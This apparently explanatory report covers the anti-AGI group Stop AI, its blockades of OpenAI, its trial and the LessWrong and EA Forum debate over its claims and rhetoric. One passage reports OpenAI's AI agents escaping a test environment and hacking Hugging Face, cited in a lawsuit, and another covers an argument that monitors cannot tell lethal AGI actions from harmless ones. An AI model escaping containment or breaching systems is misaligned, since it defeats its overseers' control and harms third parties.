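# Criticism of Stop AI within the AI safety and effective altruism communities

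## Stop AI, its charge against AI developers, and its critics

Stop AI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. The group believes that building AGI will lead to human extinction. Since 2024, its members have blocked and chained the doors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and accepted arrest for it. They call this civil disobedience, which is open, non-violent law-breaking meant to force public attention to a cause.

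Some of Stop AI's most persistent critics agree with it about the danger. They write mainly on two discussion forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. According to Futurism, the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009. It serves the rationalists, a loose community devoted to clearer reasoning that began worrying about AI early. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members rank AI among the most pressing problems.

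In this report, "moderate" means someone in or near these circles who takes AI extinction risk seriously but prefers research, policy work, persuasion or lawful protest to law-breaking and moral condemnation. The word describes a person's methods, not how alarmed they are, so Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a moderate.

### Founding and the split from PauseAI

Stop AI grew out of a quarrel inside an older protest movement, PauseAI. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to campaign lawfully for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, heads its separate American branch, PauseAI US. Sam Kirchner, a former electrical technician, and Guido Reichstadter, a jeweller with a degree in physics and mathematics, were both involved in PauseAI before they launched Stop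 AI in 2024. In 2022 Reichstadter had gone on hunger strike over climate change in Miami, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

Kirchner had been organising under the name "No AGI", which Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces to a social media hashtag. PauseAI US worked with him for a while, and the two jointly held a lawful protest outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024. Accounts of the later split agree that it was over tactics but differ on whether Kirchner and Reichstadter left or were expelled. PauseAI US said in a November 2025 statement, which an EA Forum user posted together with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that the two men founded their own group because its leadership would not let them take illegal direct action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Elmore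 told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out." *Inside the AI resistance* by Morgan (2026), who went hiking with Reichstadter, gives a gentler account in which the two men met through PauseAI and bonded over tactics it did not permit.

PauseAI US is strict about non-violence and obeying the law, and volunteers sign an agreement to do both. Organisers inspect signs and reject some, for instance if a picture of blood could suggest violence, and one volunteer's job is to make sure nobody blocks the pavement. Yet the same statement accuses AI companies of "putting the entire world at risk". PauseAI wants a temporary pause and Stop AI a permanent ban, but Elmore and her counterparts fell out over law-breaking.

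Who speaks for Stop AI has changed since then. In a July 2025 press release, Stop AI (2025) listed three co-founders: Reichstadter, Kirchner and Derek Allen. According to Morgan, Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes. Members elected Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, as leader that autumn, and in November they expelled Kirchner after he allegedly hit Hall and renounced non-violence. By April 2026, Goldman reports, five people shared the leadership, and the group described both of its best-known founders as "removed". Reichstadter still seems to have some connection to the group, though. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that he spoke at a Stop AI press conference and described him as a current affiliate.

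### Demands and theory of change

In its written proposal, Stop AI calls on governments to shut down everything connected with creating general-purpose AI models, destroy the models that already exist, and permanently ban new ones. "General-purpose" covers any model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Stop AI also wants governments to disband companies devoted solely to building such models, along with any divisions of larger companies that exist for that purpose, and to track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons.

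The proposal also limits the size of training runs, measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. Stop AI first wants the immediate destruction of any neural network that took more than 10^25 FLOPs to train, roughly GPT-4's total. It then wants the cap to fall to 10^12, ten trillion times lower, because better algorithms will let people do more with less computation. It justifies this figure by comparison with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and ran at 80 teraFLOPs. The comparison confuses a total with a speed. Watson performed 80 trillion operations every second, so it would have reached the lower cap in about an eightieth of a second. Read literally, that cap would outlaw almost every neural network in practical use. The group partly acknowledges this. It suggests phasing systems out to avoid "infrastructure collapse", but adds that collapse would be better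 than extinction and that a quick phase-out would be better than a slow one.

Other items have little to do with extinction. Stop AI would ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video and destroy what already exists, and it would let the members of a profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their work. It also wants a new federal agency staffed only by people who already believe that controlling a superhuman AI is impossible. This requirement would exclude most moderates, many of whom think the problem is very hard but are working on it. Stop AI considers that work futile. It argues that no experiment could show that a system smarter than humanity will stay safe forever, so nobody should build one.

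Some later wording is narrower. In November 2025, Hall told KALW (2025), a San Francisco radio station, that the aim was a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Such a ban would in principle allow systems that the original proposal would destroy. In Morgan's account from February 2026, however, the group seeks a ban on both AGI and superintelligence, so it is unclear whether Hall was announcing a change or just being brief.

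Stop AI bases its plan on research on non-violent resistance by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. By the group's summary, peaceful movements that draw in 3.5% of a country's population very often overthrow tyrannical governments, and peaceful protest succeeds about twice as often as armed revolt. The group plans to reach 3.5% of Americans, about 12 million people, through civil disobedience and ordinary protest, then help people in China and Russia do the same. The research is about overthrowing governments, not banning a technology. Stop AI connects the two in its proposal by calling the American government tyrannical for failing to protect its citizens from AI, though it adds that it would prefer amicable relations with officials.

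The proposal also includes a second, quite different plan. It claims that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. As a precedent, it cites Just Stop Oil, the British climate group, which it credits with ending new oil and gas licences with the support of far less than 1% of the population. Stop AI is small. It told one reporter that it had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, and roughly 20 members attended the 2026 press conference, where Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet present.

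### What the group accuses developers of

Stop AI asks for closures and bans in its current proposal, but not for anyone to be prosecuted for building AI. The July 2025 press release is harsher about conduct, saying that OpenAI "is knowingly risking everyone's lives, including the lives of people we love", but it still names no crime. Reichstadter made nearly the same accusation that September, during his hunger strike outside Anthropic, another leading AI company. In the statement posted to LessWrong as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, he called on the company's managers and employees to stop their "reckless actions". Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, quotes him saying that the companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives".

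Stronger language appears in interviews and on social media. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and long-standing opponent of what she calls AI doomerism, collected much of it in the Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. She is a hostile source, but she quotes the statements directly and dates most of them. The following list draws on her article and other reports.

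| Date | Speaker | Words about developers or their allies | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Reichstadter | Given "reasonable precaution", many AGI developers "would have a bullet put through their head" | Techdirt |
| October 2024 | Kirchner | Wants a prosecutor to charge OpenAI executives with "attempted murder of eight billion people" | Techdirt |
| October 2024 | Reichstadter | "These people want to see you dead" | Techdirt |
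| February 2025 | A Stop AI protester | "fucking murderer", to a speaker with a role at Anthropic | Transformer |
| September 2025 | Reichstadter | "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race" | Morgan |
| November 2025 | Stop AI's X account | "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth" | The Daily Beast |

The last of these is the most official. On 3 November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office went on stage at a San Francisco theatre to subpoena Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a potential witness in the activists' trial. Stop AI claimed credit for this the next day and, according to The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage*, described its blockades as attempts to slow OpenAI down in that "attempted murder". Hall had become leader about a week earlier. Reichstadter's remark about a conspiracy, however,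 came after he had left the group, if Morgan has the date right.

Stop AI uses the word "criminal" less often than complaints about the group suggest. The proposal, the press release and the statements listed above never describe a developer that way. In these documents, the activists use the word only about themselves, as in the proposal's line "our criminal records doesn't matter if we're all dead". Members may well have called developers criminals in some post or chant, but the group's own charge against developers is murder, which is at least as harsh.

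Stop AI's tone softened after Kirchner's expulsion. The group declared that it wished "no harm on anyone, including the people developing artificial superintelligence", and at a vigil at the end of 2025 a speaker called the lives of AI company workers "sacred". But the accusation persisted. A jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retirement-age organiser, in June 2026 over a blockade of OpenAI. According to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), she insisted as she went to jail that she was not the one who belonged there. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) takes its headline from her appeal to technology leaders, which implies that they have lost their humanity but could get it back.

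### Wrong act, bad person, legal offence

These statements contain three separate charges, and arguments about Stop AI tend to slide between them.

One claim is that the work is gravely wrong, and "knowingly risking everyone's lives" means only this. A person could accept it and still think that most developers are decent people who have misjudged the odds, or who believe that someone worse will build AGI if they don't. Many moderates hold roughly that view.

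Another charge is that AI developers are bad people who are greedy, don't care whether others die, or want them to. "These people want to see you dead" is a claim about motive, so it must be supported by evidence about what developers want and believe, not by evidence that AGI is dangerous.

The charge that developers are guilty of an offence under existing law is the weakest of the three as things stand. Kirchner seems to have meant it literally, since he wanted a prosecutor. Attempted murder in California requires an intent to kill. Conscious disregard for human life can support a murder charge, but only once somebody has died. So the group's more careful wording, that OpenAI knowingly takes a risk, does not describe the crime its X account named four months later. In a press notice for November 2025, Kirchner called building superintelligence "equivalent to" allowing murder, which is easier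 to defend because it is a moral comparison.

A real legal accusation is much more specific. In September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint, which cites a section of California's penal code on unauthorised computer access and a breach of specific systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even if the plaintiffs win, they will have shown that OpenAI broke a hacking law in one incident, not that building AGI is illegal.

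Some opponents of artificial superintelligence have proposed laws against developing it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one such bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. According to their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, individuals who tried to violate or evade its prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison. An earlier version of Stop AI's proposal, since deleted, would have imposed life imprisonment on anyone who broke its cap on computing power. Both proposals would punish future acts under a new law, so a person can support either without believing that today's developers are criminals.

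### The moderates and their ties to AI companies

Many people on LessWrong and the EA Forum have friends or colleagues at AI companies because, for years, a standard response to fear of AI was to work on making it safer, often at those companies. The movement's institutions also have ties to the companies. In February 2025, the Stop AI protester called Neil Buddy Shah a murderer when Shah was speaking at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference. Shah heads a global health charity and chairs the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. When Reichstadter began his hunger strike, a LessWrong commenter defended the choice of Anthropic, arguing that many employees there care about safety, so the protest would start more arguments inside the company than it would elsewhere.

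Moderates therefore know more than most outsiders about what developers believe, which makes them more credible when they say the "bad person" charge is false. But they also have personal reasons to want it to be false.

Stop AI treats many moderates as part of the problem. It has criticised Yudkowsky, and its X account called Oliver Habryka a "pro-extinction murderer", though he runs LessWrong and builds no AI systems. One of its best-known supporters, the writer Émile Torres, is a leading critic of effective altruism. PauseAI, by contrast, makes courtesy part of its strategy in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*.

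That has not always kept PauseAI from being associated with Stop AI. In the EA Forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, one commenter complains that blockading an AI company's office makes activists look like a "doomsayer caricature", though PauseAI forbids blockades. If an EA Forum reader can attribute Stop AI's tactics to PauseAI, so can a senator's aide or a newspaper reader, and much of the moderates' worry about Stop AI is that people will make this mistake. Protest researchers use the term "radical flank effect" for the effect of a movement's radical groups on support for its moderate ones. The effect is positive if that support rises and negative if it falls.

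## Objections to Stop AI's extinction claim, press release and blockade

In October 2024 Stop AI announced that its members would sit down in front of OpenAI's gate on Florida Street in San Francisco at noon on the 21st, with the aim of being put on trial. They planned to return each time the police released them, until a judge kept them in custody, and to argue at trial that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. An organiser who writes as Remmelt posted the press release's main claims on LessWrong and the EA Forum, with his own comments between them.

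Remmelt presented the press release even though he disagreed with much of it. He thought that one of its statistics made no sense, that AGI would not arrive within the year as the release suggested it might, and that the central argument contained "a reasoning leap". The people who answered him objected to Stop AI's claims, prose and blockade, but few objected to slowing AI down.

### The extinction figure and the surveys

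Stop AI put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction at "greater than 99%", in bold type with a red highlight. Joseph Miller replied on LessWrong that he respected what the group was doing but strongly wished it would drop that number. He argued that PauseAI's supporters should be Stop AI's natural allies, but that any who spoke up for it would now have to add that they didn't think extinction was certain. This problem seems avoidable, since someone who thinks AGI has a one in ten chance of killing everybody already has ample reason to want a ban.

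A commenter on the EA Forum expected the damage to go further, because readers would notice the number, look up what experts think, and find that only a fringe believed it, even among people worried about AI. Climate protesters, by contrast, can point to a large body of published science. Another commenter replied that climate science doesn't predict human extinction either, and that Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, had grown anyway. That is a fair point about how rarely the public checks, but a climate group that exaggerates can still cite a scientific consensus on warming, and Stop AI had no equivalent.

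Stop AI misreported expert surveys in its press release, which put the chance of extinction from building AGI at 14–30%. The LessWrong user momom2 replied that these figures were either false or knowingly misleading, and that it was "fair to call them lies". momom2 pointed out that the median answer was 5% in the source of the lower figure, a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Remmelt rechecked the survey and found that 14.4% was the mean, which a minority of very high answers can pull well above the median. The upper figure was the median of a smaller survey with a self-selection problem, so Stop AI's range combined one survey's mean with another's median. The AI Impacts question was also broader than the press release implied. It covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and it asked about AI advances over the next hundred years, not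 about AGI in particular.

Remmelt wrote that he had "definitely made a mistake" by checking a colleague's number too quickly, and he corrected his post. "Lies" seems too strong a word, since he had already told forum readers to distrust the range, but people who saw only the press release never got that warning. Even the inflated range contradicts the headline figure. Stop AI was citing experts for their authority while making a claim that differed from theirs by a factor of at least three.

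Several people also disliked the capital letters and exclamation marks. The LessWrong user gilch, who admired the activists' courage, called the writing "middle-school level" and warned that an unproven accusation about Altman's private life could lead to a libel suit. Remmelt broadly accepted the criticism on both forums, but said that the deadline had been short and that the text was a call to action, not a paper.

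Remmelt conceded less when Thomas Kwa accused him of endorsing crankery. Kwa was referring to the work of Forrest Landry, who argued that AGI cannot be controlled and whose arguments Remmelt had spent years explaining. Kwa listed what he saw as warning signs: invented jargon, a claimed proof without formal mathematics, appeals to Gödel's theorem and Galois theory, and text laid out like a poem. He added that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had read some of Landry's work and thought most scientists would call it crankery.

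Remmelt answered that he had never claimed a mathematical proof. He said the short lines made his claims easier to parse and the comparison with Gödel was a teaching device. He also pointed out that Anders Sandberg, a respected researcher on existential risk, was helping to put the argument into mathematical form, and asked why Sandberg would work with a crank. Above all, he wanted critics to name a false premise or an invalid step.

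Kwa replied that the burden lay on the person announcing the result. To judge Landry's work on its own terms, a reader would have to read a 517-page metaphysics book that uses words such as "proof" and "axiom" in unusual senses. Kwa is right about who bears the burden, and a busy reader is entitled to stop there. But calling an argument crankery doesn't identify its mistake, and Remmelt was entitled to ask what the mistake was.

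### Does a small yearly risk add up to 99%?

Stop AI usually argues that nobody can prove an AGI will stay safe, and in the press release it concluded from this that extinction is more than 99% likely. This doesn't follow. Nobody can prove that a new bridge will never fall down, but that alone doesn't make its collapse 99% likely. The lack of a proof might justify a precautionary rule against building AGI even if the probability of extinction were well below 99%.

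Remmelt instead made a longer argument that an AGI would be a network of machinery that keeps modifying itself while it acts on a world too complicated for it to model fully, so it could not control all of its effects. Machines also tolerate, and sometimes require, temperatures and chemicals that kill people. Over time, the components that happened to change their surroundings in ways that favored their own survival would persist and multiply, whatever goals the system as a whole pursued. Failures would build up "at some unknown rate" until conditions on Earth no longer supported human life.

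Kwa asked why failures should build up at all. Semiconductor factories are highly automated, he argued, but their faults don't accumulate until they kill everyone inside, because people and machines notice and correct errors. He also thought evolutionary arguments had misled too many good scientists to justify 99% confidence in anything.

Jeremy Gillen made the same point more precisely. As he understood the argument, a very powerful agent has some chance each year of going fatally wrong, and that chance doesn't fall quickly, so disaster becomes nearly certain over enough years. He replied that an agent able to reflect on itself would look for ways to reduce its own risk of failure, and that a world with superintelligence would avoid depending on any single system. He therefore expected most of the danger to fall in a fairly short period after AI first becomes able to kill everyone.

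Whether the total risk approaches certainty over time depends on how fast the yearly risk falls. The chance of surviving a number of years is the product of the chances of surviving each one. With a constant yearly risk r, the total risk after n years is 1 − (1 − r)^n, which approaches certainty as n grows, however small r is. If the yearly risk shrinks fast enough, the total levels off well short of certainty. The numbers below are only an illustration, and neither man proposed them.

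| Assumed risk of extinction | Total over time |
|---|---|
| 1% every year | Passes 99% after about 459 years |
| 1% in the first year, halving each year | Never exceeds about 2% |
| 1% in the first year, then a half, a third, a quarter of 1% and so on | Passes 99% after roughly 10^200 years |
| Five independent systems, each with a 1% yearly chance of failing; extinction only if at least three fail in the same year | Passes 99% after about 470,000 years |

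The third row shows why "eventually" can mislead, since the total risk there tends to 100% only over a span far longer than the age of the universe. Remmelt's rate was unknown, so even if he was right, his argument gave no reason to expect extinction this century rather than in the distant future. Few people who read ">99%" in a press release would realise that it allowed for such a long delay.

Remmelt replied that Gillen had misread the argument, which didn't require the system's goals to break. He said the system could pursue its goals faithfully and still cause lethal side effects that it had failed to detect, and that there were fundamental limits on how far it could improve its detection. Gillen agreed that such limits, if real, would answer his objection. He had looked at a list of impossibility theorems that Remmelt cited and found that the ones he recognised didn't support the point,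 so he asked Remmelt to take him through one that did.

Remmelt pointed him instead to the model Sandberg was developing. It uses "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly a process scrambles its inputs. If an AGI's actions affect the world in a sufficiently scrambled way, harmless actions closely resemble lethal ones, and no monitor can reliably tell them apart. But the model was not yet in mathematical notation.

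Gillen then granted, for the sake of argument, that every agent carries some fixed minimum risk each year. He suggested dividing control among several largely independent agents, so that the rest could restrain any one that went wrong. The last row of the table shows how much this could help. Remmelt replied that a network of machines has no stable boundaries between agents and that one part could hijack another, so the failures would not be independent. This is a good objection, because a shared cause of failure with a constant risk of only 0.1% a year would pass a cumulative risk of 99% in about 4,600 years.

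The argument still doesn't support the figure, because it assumes a shared risk that never shrinks, which Gillen had asked Remmelt to show. Limits on prediction may well mean that the yearly risk never reaches zero, but it never reaches zero in the second row of the table either, and the total there stays at about 2%. Gillen wanted a theorem showing that the risk can't fall below some fixed level above zero. Remmelt had an informal explanation of why there might be such a level, and the discussion got no further.

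### Whom a blockade is meant to impress

The LessWrong user Prometheus was tired of the whole approach. Protests the year before had been followed by a barricade, and Prometheus supposed that someone would throw soup at a painting the next year. Prometheus argued that such tactics made the cause look "low-status, unintelligent, lazy, and uninformed", and that nobody in Silicon Valley would want to be associated with it.

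Will Petillo replied that one has to ask who sees it as low-status, and whether those people matter to the plan. He summarised the theory of Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Hallam counts it as a success when people say that they support a cause but can't stand the protesters' methods, because they have said they approve of the cause. He also welcomes most people disliking the action, because the few who like it are the ones willing to take risks themselves, and passive supporters can be more trouble than they are worth. Hallam expects the group to keep growing if the authorities ignore it, and to grow faster through public sympathy if they overreact, until it is large enough to force changes that voting would not deliver in time.

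Petillo didn't accept all of this. He thought Hallam was wrong to set disruptive and gradual campaigning against each other. In his view, moderates get the results, but within limits that extremists define, so the two groups need to learn to work together.

Hallam's first step works best for a cause that people already know and like. Someone who says "I support climate action, but not like this" had a view about the climate before the road was blocked. Many people in 2024 had no settled view about AI extinction, and a blockade could easily be the first they heard of it. The theory is also a poor match for Stop AI's aim of recruiting 3.5% of Americans. A tactic meant to filter out the half-committed is poorly suited to building a mass movement, unless the small group later changes its methods.

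Very few people have turned out in support so far. About 20 joined Kaufmyn outside City Hall after her sentencing, roughly as many as when her trial opened. The wider movement has also been slow to follow. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, December 2026) described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. At the time, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic.

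Prometheus's prediction hasn't held up well either. Gazetteer SF reported that David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the safety non-profit Evitable, spoke at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known AI researchers, testified as an expert witness. The blockade had not driven all prominent researchers away from Stop AI, although testifying at a trial isn't an endorsement of chaining doors.

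### The necessity defence

Stop AI's legal plan relied on the necessity defence, the plea that a crime was justified because it prevented a greater and imminent harm. In California the defendant must show, among other things, that there was an emergency, that no adequate lawful alternative existed, and that a reasonable person would have seen the situation the same way. The ">99%" argument is awkward in court because a catastrophe that arrives at an unknown rate, perhaps over centuries, is hard to call imminent. Remmelt seems to have seen this difficulty, since he wrote that the activists would testify about harms AI was already causing as well as extinction.

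Remmelt wrote that if the group won an acquittal, it might be able to block AI offices and data centres "to our heart's content". An EA Forum commenter who had worked as an appeal court clerk explained that this was unlikely, because a trial court acquittal doesn't normally bind later courts. Even if it did, OpenAI could still have protesters removed or sue them for damages. Remmelt replied that he, too, had doubted that one win would give the group a free pass.

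Climate activists had tried the same defence, with mixed results. *Pipeline protesters cleared of charges but robbed of chance to present climate defense in court*, a ThinkProgress article, describes a Minnesota case in which a judge allowed two women who had shut off an oil pipeline to plead climate necessity. He then acquitted them before they could present that defence, because the prosecution had not proved that they damaged the pipeline.

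In California, the necessity defence is hard to use for planned protests. In an animal rights case, an appeal court held that it was unavailable because the activists had acted with premeditation and not in response to an imminent emergency, according to a summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center. A blockade announced in a press release has the same problem. The court left open a narrower defence, which the law firm Duane Morris explains in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*. Some offences, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business, require a specific intent. A defendant who honestly but wrongly believed that necessity made the act lawful may lack that intent. The defendant in the animal rights case had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor beforehand, which helped to show good faith.

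On LessWrong, gilch called the necessity defence an interesting idea but predicted it would fail if the press release was the best the group could do.

### The blockade and the trial

At first the police arrested and released the activists, as the former clerk had thought likely. Remmelt correctly predicted that they would be charged if they kept coming back.

The case that reached a jury concerned a protest at OpenAI's Third Street offices on 22 February 2025. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) gives the prosecution's account. Protesters chained and padlocked the front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property but could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, the officers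 cited them and cut the chain.

That offer weakened the necessity defence because it gave the activists a lawful alternative a few steps away. They could answer that a protest on the pavement would not stop OpenAI, but a chain that the police could cut would not stop it either.

It was bad for Hallam's dilemma too. The police neither ignored the protesters nor overreacted.

Prosecutors had also charged Reichstadter and Kirchner, but neither man stood trial with Kaufmyn. Kirchner missed a hearing on 21 November 2025 and the court issued a warrant for his arrest, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. When Kaufmyn's trial opened, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since his disappearance. Reichstadter went to jail in early December 2025 for allegedly breaching a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested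 for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reported that he was being held without bond and that the trial, due to start that week, would move to 29 January. The trial was later delayed again, and Reichstadter was free by the time it began. After Kaufmyn's sentencing, the local press still called her the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, so neither co-defendant had yet faced a jury.

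The District Attorney announced Kaufmyn's conviction on 9 June 2026. The jury found her guilty of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespass with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. Gazetteer SF reported in *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* that, according to her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of "first amendment issues", leaving three convictions.

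It is not clear whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. Mishaan planned to argue it, but the judge had not yet agreed when the trial opened. ynet later wrote that the jurors were not persuaded that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law, which implies that they considered the defence. Russell's testimony also suggests this, since an expert on AI risk could add little about who chained a door. But his evidence could also have been relevant to her intent, as in the animal rights case. If the jurors were allowed to consider necessity, they rejected it after hearing from about as strong a witness as Stop AI could hope for; if not, the defence was never tested. Either way, gilch's forecast was correct, though better writing would probably not have changed the result.

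The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. Mishaan explained that each day behind bars earned two days of credit, so she would serve seven, starting on 14 August, which is why some reports give the sentence as seven days and others as fourteen. The court also imposed fines and fees, which Kaufmyn could settle with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. The verdict surprised Kaufmyn, who said, "It really made me disappointed in humans."

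District Attorney Brooke Jenkins took the verdict as a rejection of the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Three or four misdemeanours are weak support for so broad a conclusion, and a jury in a trespass case does not decide whether AGI is dangerous. The conviction does show that the legal part of the October 2024 plan failed. Stop AI won no right to block doors, its leading blockaders were in jail or missing for part of the time, and OpenAI continued its work.

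The publicity is harder to dismiss, because Stop AI got more attention after losing in court than when the trial opened, much as Hallam would predict. The opening had drawn almost no press. Once Kaufmyn was in jail, apparently the first person anywhere jailed for a protest specifically against AI development, media as far away as Israel covered the story. Democracy Now!, in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, broadcast a message from her in the county jail, then gave most of the segment to Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers on the same danger. However, the coverage doesn't show how many viewers became more sympathetic.

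The group had begun to move its demonstrations to City Hall before the court barred Kaufmyn from OpenAI's doorstep. She said legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hopes to win over Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knows from her years teaching at City College.

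## The dispute over calling AI builders evil, murderers or criminals

The most thorough arguments for and against accusations like Stop AI's come from LessWrong and EA Forum threads, most of which don't mention the group. People there were responding to others, such as a psychologist who wanted to shame AI developers or a mathematician who thought talk of enemies was itself dangerous.

### Miller's case for stigma

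In 2025 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, urged people on LessWrong to state their fears about AI without embarrassment. He argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief, and that they take the danger more seriously when the speaker treats it as obviously serious.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, commented that this was only half of what was needed, and that people also had to condemn those who lead, staff, fund and defend the AGI industry, call them evil and ostracise them. He argued that parents denounce anyone who threatens their children, so the public will not believe people who warn of a mortal threat but refuse to blame anybody for it.

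Miller also thought stigma was effective. He argued that social primates have used ostracism to enforce cooperation for millions of years, and that stigma had helped end slavery and make the bans on chemical weapons and landmines hold. He thought a law against superintelligence would need stigma too, because police and soldiers won't enforce a ban that they don't believe is righteous. In his view, respectful conversation had failed, because after a decade of it, with well-meaning effective altruists taking jobs inside the companies, development was speeding up and salaries were rising. He said developers who had felt the shame could redeem themselves by blowing the whistle and joining the campaign.

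The argument about credibility applies only to people who already share Miller's judgement, because moderates who don't think developers are evil aren't hiding anything when they decline to say so. Replying under his own post, Soares thought it fair to ask whether someone lacks courage if they privately believe the work is evil but avoid the word out of social discomfort. He treated "Are people working at AI companies evil?" as a separate question that was likely to derail the discussion.

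Miller's claim about the decade of politeness has better support. In *Agrippa's Shortform*, an earlier EA Forum thread, Agrippa complained of constantly meeting effective altruists who did ordinary capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful, and of getting a shrug in response to any ethical question. One commenter defended the charitable norms, arguing that capabilities jobs were excellent training for later safety work. Asked about it four years later, the commenter conceded that Agrippa had been "significantly closer to the correct position", but added that nobody had worked out how to separate capabilities research from safety research, and so whom to ostracise.

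So the community probably was too comfortable. But the friendliness that failed included very little criticism. Its failure is no evidence against what others in Agrippa's thread had suggested, which was to stay cordial while telling capabilities researchers plainly that their work was very harmful.

### Evil work and evil people

The LessWrong user TsviBT agreed with Miller that the conflict was moral and political as well as technical, but wanted critics to condemn actions and goals rather than people. TsviBT wrote that a critic may say "The work you're doing is evil", or tell a researcher who ignores expert warnings that they will share responsibility for killing everyone. A critic should not say "You're evil", except to a few people, such as anyone who on reflection endorses human extinction. TsviBT took the distinction from a Talmud story in which Rabbi Meir prayed for some local hooligans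 to die, until his wife Berurya pointed out that the psalm he relied on was a prayer for sins to cease, not sinners.

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, judged the work of the big AI companies if anything more harshly than Miller did. He thought that most people at these companies were contributing to "the worst atrocity in human history", and that a body like the UN might reasonably prosecute and imprison nearly all of them. Yet he wouldn't call most of them evil, a word he reserved for people who would reliably do great harm in almost any setting. Miller complained that Pace was saying the same thing in "gentler euphemisms".

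"Atrocity" is hardly a euphemism, and the two claims differ. If developers are evil in Pace's sense, they will go on doing harm wherever they work next, but Miller's plan for redemption assumes that most of them would behave well once they felt ashamed. His historical examples also support TsviBT's position. He said that campaigners had stigmatised slavery, landmines and chemical weapons, which are practices and objects, not people.

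Another commenter challenged Pace's definition with the example of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. The commenter argued that Eichmann was surely evil, even though he was apparently a good husband and father and so wasn't awful in every setting. Pace replied that he had thought of Eichmann as a dull careerist. A user called Said corrected him, pointing out that historians such as Bettina Stangneth have concluded that Eichmann was a committed Nazi who posed as a faceless bureaucrat at his trial. Said then hinted, and later stated outright, that careerism without moral reflection described many people at AI companies.

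Eichmann is a poor comparison for AI developers because, according to the corrected history, he was proud of the deaths, while they hope nobody will die. A better comparison suggested in the thread was Thomas Midgley, who kept insisting that leaded petrol was safe even when shown evidence that it wasn't.

Pace also worried that the accusation could be wrong, because calling someone evil tells decent people to shun them and take away their power, and an accuser can't undo that by saying "oops". Miller answered that this risk was exactly why making the accusation took courage, and that the public would read caution as a lack of conviction. Willingness to risk injustice shows that the accuser is confident, but it isn't evidence that the accusation is true, and someone else suffers most of the harm if it is false.

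### Whom the stigma would reach

TsviBT also warned that calling people evil leaves them no way to change gradually, which is how people usually revise their beliefs, friendships and sense of their own lives. Miller accepted that he was polarising people and thought it better to do so while critics still had some leverage.

Boaz Barak, one of the people he hoped to shame, then joined the thread. Barak works at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He doubted that the tactic would be effective and said that the thread did not make him want to deal with the people in it. Much of his extended family had been killed in the Holocaust, and he found the comparison with Eichmann abhorrent. He added that he had chosen his job because he took the risk from AI very seriously, and that he was open to talking with people who disagreed with him.

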